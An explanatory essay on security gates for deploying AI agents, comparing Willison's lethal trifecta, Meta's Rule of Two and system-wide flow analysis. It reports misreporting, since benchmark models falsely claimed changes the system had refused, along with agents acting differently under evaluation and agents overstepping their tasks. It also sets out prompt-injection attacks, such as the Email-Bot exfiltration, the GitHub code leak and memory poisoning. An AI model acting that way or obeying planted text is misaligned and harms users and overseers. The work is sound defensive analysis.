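# Simple configuration checklists as go or no-go gates for deploying AI agents

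## What a deployment gate for an AI agent has to decide

A deployment gate for an AI agent is a check that an organisation uses to decide whether to put the agent into use. Some security practitioners favour a few questions about what the agent can read, reach and do, with certain combinations of answers stopping the deployment. Others think such a short check is not enough to make the decision. They would examine the whole system around the agent, or how well the agent withstands attacks.

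### Agents, tools and sessions

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search the web, open a mailbox or make a payment. The model only produces text. When it writes the name of a tool and the details of the call, the surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result as more text, and the model continues from there. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), therefore defines an agent as one or more generative models plus scaffolding, the software that gives a model its tools. A larger system may contain several sub-agents and more software to coordinate them, and some systems run with little or no human oversight.

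A model without tools can only suggest steps for its user to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user as the model's hands, opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email. A model with tools does this work itself, which removes the person who might have noticed an odd step before carrying it out.

Some gates apply to a single session rather than to the agent as a whole. A session is one run of an agent with one context window, which is the text the model processes: the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the tools have returned so far. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a proposed limit on which capabilities an agent may combine, treats a new session as a fresh context window, so a web page from one session does not carry over to the next. That holds only if the agent does not save notes to a memory that later sessions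 load.

A connector standard lets a tool from one company work with an agent from another. One example is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. In the specification of the Model Context Protocol (2025), hosts are the AI applications, clients are the connectors inside them, and servers supply data and tools. By July 2026 developers were downloading the main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to the release announcement of the Model Context Protocol (2026). The same release removed the protocol's own "sessions", which kept track of a connection and are different from an agent's sessions.

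Such a standard matters to a gate mainly because it lets people other than the agent's developer change what the agent can do. The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warned that MCP encourages users to mix tools from different sources. Each tool may be harmless alone, and no vendor sees the combination.

### Why planted instructions work

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent reads. The model may then follow them as if they came from its user. Willison coined the term by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate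 hides a sentence in their CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply.

Database engineers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which mark some input as data that the engine never runs as a command. Telephone engineers had solved a similar problem earlier. Old exchanges carried control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024) describes how engineers stopped this by moving the control signals to a separate channel.

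Language models have no such second channel. Everything in the context window reaches the model as one sequence of text. Developers label parts of it as the user's message or a tool's output, but these labels only loosely constrain the model's behavior. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how models internally represent who is speaking and found that injected text occupies the same internal space as the trusted role it imitates, whatever its label. Labels and delimiters are therefore useful, but they are not a hard security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

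Whether anyone can build a firm boundary is an open research question. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) poses it with the qualifier "if attainable" and adds that a boundary would not be enough. Hostile data can still do damage through the details an agent passes to a tool, even when the agent obeys no planted instruction. For example, a false account number in an invoice can end up in a payment.

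Current models are still susceptible to misleading text in the data they read. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) planted such text in chat messages, ticket comments and other business records, and all 19 models tested followed it at least once. David C advises designers to assume the worst case, that an attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. Organisations should then reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack. If they cannot tolerate the remaining risk, the task may not suit a language model. A deployment gate sets a rule for deciding whether that risk is tolerable.

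### Configuration, attack tests and monitoring

A configuration gate permits or forbids deployment based on what an agent can read, reach and do, without testing how it behaves. In Meta's example, an email assistant reads messages from anyone who writes in, has access to the user's existing mail, and can send replies. A reviewer can establish all of this from the list of tools and permissions alone. The gates that practitioners discuss most stop or restrict an agent that combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out (Willison's "lethal trifecta" and, in a wider form, Meta's Rule of Two). Under these gates, the assistant cannot run unsupervised with its current tools and permissions.

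The configuration gate's verdict does not depend on the model, so it stays the same even if an organisation replaces a weak model with a far more resistant one. The gate is therefore stable, but it does not measure a difference between models that may be large.

Testing under attack measures that difference. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one large example, a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The organisers gave 464 participants 41 scenarios in which an agent was using tools, writing code or operating a computer screen, and let them control one piece of content that the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and also hid it from the user in its final reply. After removing duplicates, the organisers had about 272,000 attempts and 8,648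 successes. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, two 2025 models that a configuration gate would have treated alike.

Dziemian and colleagues present these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not as the frequency of attacks in the world, because participants saw the conversation in advance and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom have that information. A few skilled participants also had a disproportionate influence on the results, so a company that runs its own test with less able attackers may get a reassuring number for that reason alone.

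Results also go out of date and do not transfer well between kinds of work. The organisers have rerun the competition repeatedly to keep both the models and the attacks current, most recently in August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). In the Eon benchmark, a model's failure rate differed widely between seven categories of work, which is a reason to test an agent on the work it will do. Six national cyber security agencies also warn in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) that agents may behave differently while under evaluation.

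The remaining kind of evidence is monitoring, which means watching the agent in use. David C points out that an attacker usually has to refine an attack over several tries, so a run of failed tool calls can give a warning before an attack succeeds. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to the software security project OWASP, argued for live monitoring at a conference and said it has to run at the speed of the agents, because an attack can unfold in minutes.

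Agents are hard to monitor. The six agencies note that agents can act faster than people can follow and that their logs are long, repetitive and loosely structured. The agent's own account is a poor substitute for monitoring. In 290 of the runs in which models broke the Eon benchmark's rules, the model made a false claim, most often that it had made a change the system had refused. The lesson drawn from those runs is to record tool results outside the model. Monitoring produces evidence only after the agent has started work, so it cannot settle the first decision to deploy, only later ones such as whether to give the agent more access. The agencies recommend phased deployment partly so that monitoring can be used for those later decisions.

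### The appeal of a short gate

A short gate has practical advantages over these alternatives. The reviewer needs only a description of the agent and perhaps an hour, while an attack test needs an environment, attackers and a fresh round whenever the model changes. The gate is also repeatable, because two reviewers who agree on the facts must reach the same verdict, whereas the same model can respond differently to the same text each time. Finally, the reviewer needs no expertise in attacks. The competition's dependence on a few strong participants suggests that such expertise is scarce.

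There is demand for quick decisions. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026), in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*, found wide agreement among those who answered NIST that agents bring novel security threats and that these concerns are holding back adoption. Most respondents did not want a new regime, and the most common position in the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) was to extend existing security frameworks. A few extra questions fit easily into a review that a company already runs. The six agencies' guidance is 28 pages long and recommends dozens of practices, which a small team would struggle to apply to every agent.

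Short gates are incomplete, as their proponents mostly acknowledge. Meta claims that its rule "deterministically" reduces the severity of the risks, but says that it supplements ordinary security principles and is not sufficient on its own. Fogel describes Meta's rule and Willison's trifecta as "helpful heuristics" and not complete defences. A gate also assesses the agent only as it is on the day of the review, and MCP makes connectors so easy to add that an approval can go out of date within an afternoon. The six agencies give the example of a procurement agent whose owner checks its permissions only at first deployment. An attacker later compromises a minor tool in its workflow and inherits the agent's access to payments and contracts.

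### Misses and false alarms

Any gate can err in two directions. A miss, or false negative, is an exploitable agent that the gate lets through. A false alarm, or false positive, is an agent that the gate stops although it is not exploitable in the way the gate is meant to prevent. Two ratios summarise the errors:

- The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of exploitable agents.
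- Precision is the number of exploitable agents among those stopped, divided by the number stopped.

To illustrate the ratios with invented figures, suppose a company has 1,000 agents, 50 of which are exploitable. Its gate stops 400 agents, including 40 of the exploitable ones.

| Invented figures | Exploitable | Not exploitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 40 | 360 | 400 |
| Approved | 10 | 590 | 600 |
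| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The gate misses 10 of the 50 exploitable agents, a miss rate of 20%. Of the 400 agents it stops, 40 are exploitable, so its precision is 10% and the company has needlessly halted the other 360. Of the 600 it approves, 10 are exploitable, or 1.7%, compared with 5% if there were no gate.

The checklist does better than chance. Stopping 400 agents at random would catch about 20 of the 50 and leave the other 30 among the 600 approved, a rate of 5%. Stopping all 1,000 would bring the miss rate to zero, so a low miss rate alone doesn't show that a gate is good. The miss rate is also much harder to learn than precision. The company can estimate precision by investigating the agents it stopped, but to find its miss rate it would have to look for weaknesses in agents it has already approved.

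The 1.7% is the share of approved agents that an attacker could exploit, not the chance of an attack. For accidents, which happen more or less at random, the share is a fair guide to the risk. A stray document that confuses any susceptible agent will reach one about once in 60 times. By keeping 40 of the 50 susceptible agents out of use, the gate removes four fifths of the exposure to such accidents.

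An attacker who can reach all 600 approved agents and probes them in random order will find the first of the ten exploitable ones, on average, at about the 55th agent. Without the gate, it would have been at about the 20th. The gate makes the search longer but does not stop it from succeeding, and if the ten share a cause, such as the same overlooked way of sending data out, the first success leads quickly to the others. Repeated attempts also help an attacker against a single agent. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts, and even a 0.5% success rate means one success in every 200 tries. Willison makes the same point about filters sold as catching 95% of attacks, which in web security is "very much a failing grade".

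The company's chance of at least one successful attack could therefore be almost anything. It is close to zero if nobody targets the company or if attackers can't place text where its agents will read it, and close to 100% if a patient attacker can reach every agent unnoticed.

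## The case for a hard stop when three properties meet

Supporters of a hard stop plan for an attacker who keeps trying until something works. They accept that an agent will sometimes obey planted instructions, and they try to limit the harm by withholding one of the three capabilities an attacker needs to steal data.

### Willison's argument

Willison set out the argument in June 2025. His lethal trifecta consists of private data, untrusted content and external communication, and he defines the last two broadly. Untrusted content is any text or image that an attacker might control and that might reach the model, so an ordinary inbox qualifies. External communication covers any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or gives the user a link to click.

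Willison's argument starts from the fact that models may follow any instructions that reach them, "whether or not they came from their operator". He does not claim that every attack succeeds. A developer can tell the model to ignore planted instructions, but an attacker can phrase them in endless ways, and the developer cannot know that the warning will work against all of them.

Filters have the same weakness. Willison had already called a 95% catch rate a failing grade, and in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, a running collection on his website, he later said the same of 99%, because an attacker will find the remaining 1%. Simple arithmetic supports him. If each attempt gets through with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts gets through is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The attacker has better than even odds after 14 attempts if p is 5%, and after 69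 if p is 1%.

Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker gains less than the formula suggests by resending the same text and more by learning from each refusal. *The Attacker Moves Second*, by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, which Willison (2025) discusses in *New prompt injection papers*, provides strong evidence about attackers who learn. It tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and related attacks, most of which were originally reported to have near-zero attack success rates. Attacks that adapted to the defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The defence that held up best let through none of the fixed test examples but 71% of the automated adaptive attacks. A group of 500 people competing for $20,000 defeated every defence they faced.

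Those results date from October 2025, and defences have improved since then. In August 2026 Willison discussed an evaluation, commissioned by Anthropic, of its coding agent Claude Code. The agent ran in auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action so that the user doesn't have to. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. Willison said he would love to believe that Anthropic had solved the problem but wanted more independent confirmation, and he doubted that any such mode could stop a malicious software package. He planned to work harder on running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Even if the attempts were independent, 720 failures in a row would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%.

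If no filter is certain to work, Willison argues, the only reliable way to prevent this kind of data theft is to remove one of the three properties. Even if a model follows a planted instruction, it cannot leak private data it cannot access, and it cannot send data anywhere without an outbound channel. He considers the outbound channel the easiest of the three to remove, because the agent can still read private files and outside material. Willison listed 17 reported cases of this kind in commercial products since April 2023, and the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route that the data took out.

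An article in The Economist argued instead that developers should accept that models sometimes fail and add enough redundancy to cope. It compared them with Victorian engineers, who built in extra strength because they could not trust the quality of their iron. Willison agreed that language models call for this approach in general, but not in security. Extra beams make a collapse less likely because weak iron fails only where the load happens to exceed its strength. Redundancy protects less well against an attacker, who deliberately searches for a case where every safeguard fails.

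Willison addressed his advice mainly to people who connect tools to an agent themselves. He had written about research on how developers can redesign an application so that planted text has less influence, but people who only choose connectors cannot do this. He concluded that the only safe course for them is to avoid combining the three properties.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on October 31, 2025. It credited both Willison's trifecta and Chromium's Rule of 2, an older rule for writing browser code that handles untrustworthy input. Meta's rule is meant to apply until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably. In the meantime, to avoid the most serious consequences, an agent should have at most two of these three properties within a session:

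- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs. Inbound emails and web pages are the usual examples.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data, which includes company secrets, source code and the settings of live systems.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally. Changing state means writing, overwriting or deleting something outside the conversation.

Some tasks need all three properties. If the agent cannot split such a task by starting a new session, under Meta's rule it should not operate autonomously. At a minimum it needs supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The rule is therefore a hard stop on unsupervised operation, and an agent with all three properties may still be deployed with supervision. How much protection this gives depends on how carefully people check what the agent does.

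Meta also lets an agent change configuration during a session if the change breaks the path from untrusted input through sensitive access to a harmful action. In its example, an agent starts with A and C, browsing the internet without access to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch to A and B, gaining access to the internal systems but losing the ability to communicate. It still has A because the web pages it read remain in its context window. A planted instruction can still influence what the agent looks up, but the agent cannot send the results to anyone.

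The switch has to be one-way because the context window now also contains private data. If the agent reconnected to the internet, it would have all three properties at once. Meta's short description covers only disabling communication, but under the rule's definition of C, the agent would also have to lose the ability to change state. Otherwise, a web page it read earlier could cause it to alter the internal systems.

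### Email-Bot and three other examples

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, a hypothetical agent that summarises and answers the user's mail. An attacker sends the user a spam email with planted instructions. Email-Bot reads it, collects private messages from the inbox and forwards them to the attacker. The attack needs all three properties, and Meta shows how restricting any one of them would stop it.

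The first option is to restrict A, so that Email-Bot processes only messages from trustworthy senders such as close friends, and the spam never reaches the context window. The user loses summaries of mail from strangers, which for many people is the mail that most needs sorting, and is still exposed if an attacker takes over a friend's account.

The second is to remove B by running the bot without any sensitive data or systems, for instance in a test environment. Planted instructions may still take control of the bot, but it can't reach anything of value. This design is the safest but the least useful. An email assistant, for example, can't do its job without access to the user's email.

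The third option is to restrict C. Email-Bot reads everything but can send new messages only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. It keeps most of its value, but the user has some extra work or the bot can write to fewer people. This option is in line with Willison's preference for cutting the outbound channel.

Meta gives three more hypothetical agents, each of which restricts a different property.

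| Agent | What it keeps | What it restricts | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public travel assistant | A and B: it searches the web and holds the user's private information | C | A person confirms every reservation or payment. The agent opens only web addresses that trusted sources have returned, never ones it has put together itself. |
| Web research assistant | A and C: it reads the pages it finds, fills in forms and sends requests to any address | B | The browser runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment, with no saved session data. The agent gets little private information beyond the user's request, and the user learns how it might be shared. |
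| Internal coding agent | B and C: it reaches some live company systems and changes them | A | Software filters everything the agent reads according to who wrote it. People review material that the filter has wrongly blocked. |

In most of these designs the agent gives up only part of a property. The travel assistant still makes web requests, and the third version of Email-Bot still sends mail. A reviewer has to judge whether a restriction is strict enough to count as removing the property, which is harder than checking whether the agent can send email at all. For example, if the list of trusted recipients included a mailbox that anyone could read, Email-Bot would nominally satisfy the rule but could still leak the inbox.

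### Where the two tests differ

Willison's test covers only data theft, while Meta's also covers damage. An agent that fails Willison's test also has all three of Meta's properties, because private data falls under B and external communication under C. The reverse is not true. Suppose an agent reads support tickets from the public and can edit a company's live customer database, but can't send anything out. It passes Willison's test, but Meta's rule rightly treats it as having all three properties, because a planted instruction in a ticket could make it delete or corrupt records.

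Meta's rule is more lenient in two other respects. It counts properties within a session, so a company can divide a task between sessions that each have only two. It also allows all three in one session under supervision. Willison's June post allows neither and advises people to avoid the combination.

Willison welcomed the wider scope. He had found the trifecta the most successful way to explain prompt injection to developers, but its one problem was that it left out the "even nastier" things an agent with powerful tools could do. He called Meta's rule the best practical advice available while no dependable defence exists. He then updated his post to object that Meta's diagram marked every combination of two properties as "safe", including untrusted input with the power to change state. He pointed out that this pair can do harm without any private data, and that making an exception for it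 would complicate a rule that simply allows any two properties.

Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data. An agent without B may write and communicate freely, but not with "any systems that matter" to the user's security. His example was an agent that is tightly sandboxed or isolated from live systems. Meta also changed the label on the diagram from "safe" to "lower risk".

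The reply answers the objection, but it makes B much broader. If B includes every system whose alteration would matter, then any agent that can make a damaging change has both B and C. For damage, as opposed to theft, the rule then depends only on whether the agent reads untrusted content and whether it can change anything important. For example, an agent might read comments from the public and update a company's website, but hold no private data. Given these same facts, a reviewer who reads B as "private data" would approve the agent, while one who follows Ayzenberg would count the website as a sensitive system and require supervision.

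Meta acknowledges that the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes, invented facts or excessive privileges, or against people who use agents to send spam or become more capable attackers. It also does not prevent the milder effects of prompt injection, such as false information in an answer. A design that satisfies the rule can still fail if, for instance, a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta therefore tells developers not to treat the rule as sufficient and to keep applying least privilege, the principle that an agent should have only the access its task requires.

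Meta also expects the rule to fit some popular uses badly, such as agents that work in the background, where stopping to ask a person would be disruptive or ineffective. The company is researching whether other AI systems could supervise agents instead. That would meet the clause about other means of validation only if the supervising system were reliable, and Willison's case against filters applies to such a system too.

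### Lockdown Mode

ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a consumer product built on much the same idea. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (February 2026) described it as an optional setting for a small group of people at high risk, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and called it "not necessary for most users". It was first available to institutions such as companies, universities and healthcare providers. In June OpenAI began to extend it to personal and small business accounts.

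The mode restricts the outbound channel. ChatGPT can still read private files and untrusted content, but fixed rules switch off many of the routes by which data could leave. For example, web browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network that could carry data to an attacker who controls a web page.

Willison approved of this design because the restrictions don't depend on an AI system's judgment, which a sufficiently devious attack might subvert. He also concluded that if some users need Lockdown Mode for protection, ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect everyone else against a determined attempt to extract data.

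Lockdown Mode removes a good deal of ChatGPT's functionality. According to OpenAI's help page, *Lockdown Mode*, it disables agent mode and deep research, which carries out longer investigations. ChatGPT may not show images in ordinary answers and cannot download files for analysis. Users cannot give network access to code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its built-in editor. Search results may be out of date or missing. On personal accounts, the mode also blocks live access to outside services and changes made through connected apps, wherever these conflict with its protections. The Next Web's *OpenAI adds Lockdown Mode to ChatGPT to block data theft* concluded that ChatGPT loses most of what makes its agent and research features useful. People can still upload files and generate images, which is enough for someone who mainly wants help with confidential documents.

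Instructions planted in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still reach the model in Lockdown Mode and cause a wrong answer. OpenAI also does not guarantee that the mode prevents data leaks. It lists connected apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques as remaining risks. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A person with a personal account can also turn it off for a single chat, which is enough for an attack.

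Apps are the largest gap for companies, because the mode does not automatically disable them in managed workspaces, where an administrator decides which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises avoiding untrusted apps, and avoiding actions that write data, even in trusted apps, unless an attacker would be unable to see the result. Writing data can also leak it. An agent that can edit a page visible to outsiders can publish data there without sending a message, so a reviewer who asks only about messages and web requests would miss that risk.

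Outside Lockdown Mode, OpenAI warns users about features that carry extra risk instead of blocking them. It puts an "Elevated Risk" label on certain network features in ChatGPT, its Atlas browser and Codex, and lets users decide whether to use them. OpenAI plans to remove the label from a feature once security has improved enough for general use.

### Who requires the test and who only recommends it

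Willison and Meta originated the test, but neither presents it as a binding launch requirement. Willison gives advice to developers and users. Meta calls its rule a "useful framework for developers today" and does not state that its own agents must satisfy it before launch. Meta does suggest automating the rule by having tools connected through MCP declare which of the properties they involve. The agent's software could then allow an action, refuse it or ask for approval, according to the developer's policy.

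Practitioners often use the tests to explain the risk, as *Agentic AI and Security*, an article for software developers on Martin Fowler's website, does with the trifecta. McKerchar's *Inside the lethal trifecta*, written for the security company Sophos, cites both tests but does not recommend rejecting agents that fail them. In his view, the capabilities people want from an agent (reading their data, understanding outside context and taking action) push it "firmly into dangerous territory", and pilot projects fail when agents are too constrained to be useful. He advises companies to assume that an attacker will gain control of the model and to limit the damage with safeguards outside it, such as sandboxes, hidden credentials and network traffic monitoring.

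McKerchar accepts that a complete allowlist, which permits listed destinations and refuses all others, would take an agent out of the trifecta. He objects that an agent behind a tight list cannot research freely or call new services, and that someone has to update the list for every new connection. He also described the threat in 2026 as "still mostly theory", since the best-known examples were research demonstrations, although Google had found 32% more malicious attempts in public web pages in February 2026 than in the previous November. The disagreement is therefore partly about timing, because a hard stop brings these drawbacks at once and McKerchar would rather use the period before large attacks to put containment in place.

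*Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI's August guide for heads of security, tells companies to review capabilities together as well as singly. It warns that access to sensitive data paired with the ability to send externally "creates a disclosure path". But it does not prohibit combining all three properties, and it names neither test. Before a company extends what an agent can reach, the guide asks for an "expansion gate", a record of how the agent might fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions and which sensitive actions need approval. The guide ends with a checklist to help decide which agents are ready for production. The checklist covers ownership, potential damage, realistic attack tests and the ability to intervene, so an agent with all three properties could pass.

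In one of the guide's examples, an agent summarises customer cases and drafts replies, which gives it sensitive records and a possible way to send messages outside the company. If the cases also contain text that customers wrote, Willison's test would stop this agent, while Meta's would allow it if a person approved each reply. OpenAI also recommends independent approval before sending, but adds that approval does not remove the agent's access to the records or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. The company should therefore also limit the data the agent can access.

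The guide also considers whether an action falls within the agent's assigned task, which neither three-property test covers. In another example, an agent that processes invoices notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. Even if the supplier and the amount are permitted, the renewal falls outside the agent's task because it commits the company to a contract. This can happen without an attacker.

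Government guidance does not set a three-property rule either. The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate co-wrote with five other agencies, and that CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced on May 1, mentions neither test, but it is stricter than both on sensitive data. It recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An organisation that followed this literally would keep agents away from most private data, even if the agents read nothing untrusted and had no outbound channel. The guidance also calls for human approval of high-impact actions, and suggests checkpoints for actions such as deleting critical records or sending data out of the network. It says the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. Organisations are not required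 to follow these recommendations.

In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the advice for individuals. It was responding to an incident in which an agent removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user had asked for, and then could not reverse the change. The agency treated this as a case of misaligned goals and unintended behaviour. Meta says its rule does not cover this kind of mistake.

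The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on August 20, while it prepares formal guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice asks organisations to decide how much autonomy a system needs and work out what could go wrong before deployment. It also asks them, where possible, to block network connections by default and allow only the ones they need. That restricts the outbound channel, as Willison would, but the advice applies whether or not the agent has the other two properties. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced Singapore's framework for agents in January. That framework is also guidance, and it recommends technical and non-technical measures.

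None of these organisations has published a three-property test that an agent must pass before launch, though a company might enforce one internally. Among the products and policies described here, Lockdown Mode comes closest to a binding test. In a managed workspace, an administrator can assign staff to a Lockdown Mode role, and its restrictions apply even if another role would grant the blocked capability. However, the role restricts what those employees can do with ChatGPT and does not control whether the company may deploy its own agent.

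## The case for checking the whole system instead of each agent

Both three-property tests examine one agent at a time. Their critics think a single agent is the wrong unit to check, because agents share tools and pass text and data to each other. Suppose one agent reads email from strangers, a second looks up company records and a third makes payments. No agent has all three properties, but the group does, and an instruction in an email could reach the agent that makes payments. The critics prefer flow analysis, which traces which tools and agents each piece of data or text can reach throughout the system.

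### Toxic flow analysis

Even a single agent can combine its tools in ways that nobody planned, because it picks its next tool based on the text it has just read, whereas conventional software follows steps its programmers set. Invariant Labs (2025), a research group at the security company Snyk, concluded that a security review has to consider every possible combination of tools. Ten tools allow 1,023 combinations and twenty allow more than a million, so reviewers need software to check them all.

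Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) describes the group's two-step method, toxic flow analysis. The software first builds a graph of the sequences in which an agent could call its tools. The graph records how trustworthy each tool's output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could send data out. The software then looks for "toxic flows", sequences that would break security, and scores them. It can use both the agent's configuration and records of what the agent has done.

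The main example is an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, where developers store and discuss code. An attacker planted an instruction in a public discussion. The agent read the instruction, fetched data from the user's private code and published it. This agent had all three properties, so simply counting them would have stopped it too. A flow graph also shows the path that caused the problem, from public discussions through private code to a public page, so the owner can cut that path and keep the agent's other functions.

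Invariant Labs released the method as a preview in a scanner for MCP tools, and its announcement gives no figures for missed flows or false alarms. Thoughtworks' *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), an entry in the software consultancy's guide to new techniques, calls the method promising but at an early stage. The entry describes the output as potentially unsafe paths to investigate further, which falls short of a go or no-go decision.

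### Why safe parts can be unsafe together

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a mathematical argument for looking beyond single components. Its model has a set of capabilities and a set of rules. Each rule makes a new capability available once certain others are all present. For any starting set of capabilities A, the closure cl(A) is everything that can be reached from A by applying the rules repeatedly. A is safe when cl(A) contains nothing from the set F of forbidden outcomes, that is, when cl(A) ∩ F = ∅.

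The theorem is that two safe sets can have an unsafe union. The proof needs only three elements, u₁, u₂ and f, and the rule that u₁ and u₂ together produce f, which is forbidden. The sets {u₁} and {u₂} are each safe because the rule requires both elements, but their union produces f. For instance, u₁ could be reading customer records, u₂ posting to a public page, and f publishing the records.

Spera acknowledges that the mathematical observation is not new and that security researchers have studied dangerous combinations of privileges for decades. In practice, the observation means that an organisation cannot establish that a system is safe by vetting each component separately, however carefully.

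The theorem counts against applying the three-property test only to the parts of a system. It does not refute the test, which is itself a rule about a combination. The paper also shows that every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, which supports the hard stop. Removing a capability therefore never makes a safe system unsafe, at least in a model where capabilities only add to what a system can do. In practice, a capability may also restrain the others, as a monitoring tool does.

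The same paper proposes testing a team by pooling the capabilities of all its agents and checking whether the pool contains any minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe if any one capability is removed. Identifying these sets can take a lot of computation, but an organisation could do it once and reuse the list. The test assumes that the agents can combine all their capabilities, so a company with an email agent, a records agent and a payment agent would fail even if the three never communicated. Avoiding that false alarm requires knowing which agents can communicate.

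Spera examined 900 sequences of tool use from two public benchmarks to find out how common joint dependencies are. In 42.6% of the sequences, at least one step needed several earlier capabilities together. These were ordinary dependencies, such as needing both a flight and a hotel booking before issuing an itinerary, so the figure does not measure how many systems are unsafe. An automated rule identified many of the dependencies, and a replication on two other datasets was still pending.

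Checking components in pairs is not enough either. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026), which studied the software around a model, found cases where every component and every pair was safe but three components together produced unsafe behaviour. The three-property test has the same structure, since it accepts any two of Willison's properties but not all three.

### Who is responsible for the connections

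The standards that connect agents leave similar gaps. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined five protocols, including MCP, that agents use to reach tools or work with each other. The researchers translated the specifications into formal models and used a program to search them for sequences of up to 12 operations that broke a security requirement. Eight more models connected two protocols, or two copies of the same one. Of the 43 requirements that should have held across these connections, 30 failed.

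In one of these failures, text from an MCP tool passed through connecting software into a second protocol, which agents use to delegate work. An agent there gained more authority than its original grant allowed, and neither protocol kept a complete record of how this happened. The failure did not occur in either protocol alone. The figure of 30 out of 43 comes from small models and requirements that the researchers chose, and they warn against reading it as an estimate of how many real systems are vulnerable.

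Zheng and colleagues also examined who was supposed to prevent such failures and found that no protocol made anyone responsible for the connection. In one of their examples, one tool fetches web pages and another reads local files. Both can work as intended while an agent uses them together to leak a file. Even if each vendor answers a security checklist truthfully for its own tool, those answers don't cover the combination. A company that runs a deployment gate would have to assess that itself.

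Planted text passes between agents in practice. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) tested a six-agent system, in which attacks through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Attacks that spread through the system succeeded 28% of the time but did the most damage per success, because compromising one agent compromised the rest.

An agent can also be misled without receiving the planted text. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) describes a chain in which an attacker misled a worker agent. The worker then reported its false conclusion to an aggregator, an agent that combines other agents' reports. The aggregator saw neither the attack nor the original source. When the researchers gave the aggregators the source, errors fell to zero for all five tested, although the workers were still misled. A reviewer who looked only at the aggregator's own tools would have found no attacker-controlled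 input.

Memory can carry text between sessions of the same agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes a flaw in ChatGPT's Mac app that let a malicious document or website plant an instruction in the app's long-term memory. The app then sent the user's later conversations to an attacker. Meta's Rule of Two counts properties within a session, so a reviewer applying it gets the right answer here only if they treat the memory as untrusted input.

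### The accounts-payable team

*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (Alhindi, 2026) gives a worked example with a live test, using a team of five agents that pay a small firm's suppliers. A coordinator takes requests from the user and divides up the work. Only the email agent can read suppliers' emails. The invoice agent compares suppliers' invoices with the firm's orders and receipts. The approval agent approves payments and the payment agent makes them, so neither can pay anyone alone.

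The agents run on seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls what each program can access). Computer-checked proofs show that, in certain configurations, a program can read or change only what its permissions allow. Each agent and tool runs in its own compartment. An agent can call a tool or pass work to another agent only if the designer granted that permission before the system started.

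Alhindi labels the tools' functions according to the Rule of Two. The label U marks a function that brings in untrusted content, P marks one that gives the agent private data, and C marks one that can alter something or communicate externally. No agent has all three labels, so every agent passes the rule when reviewed alone.

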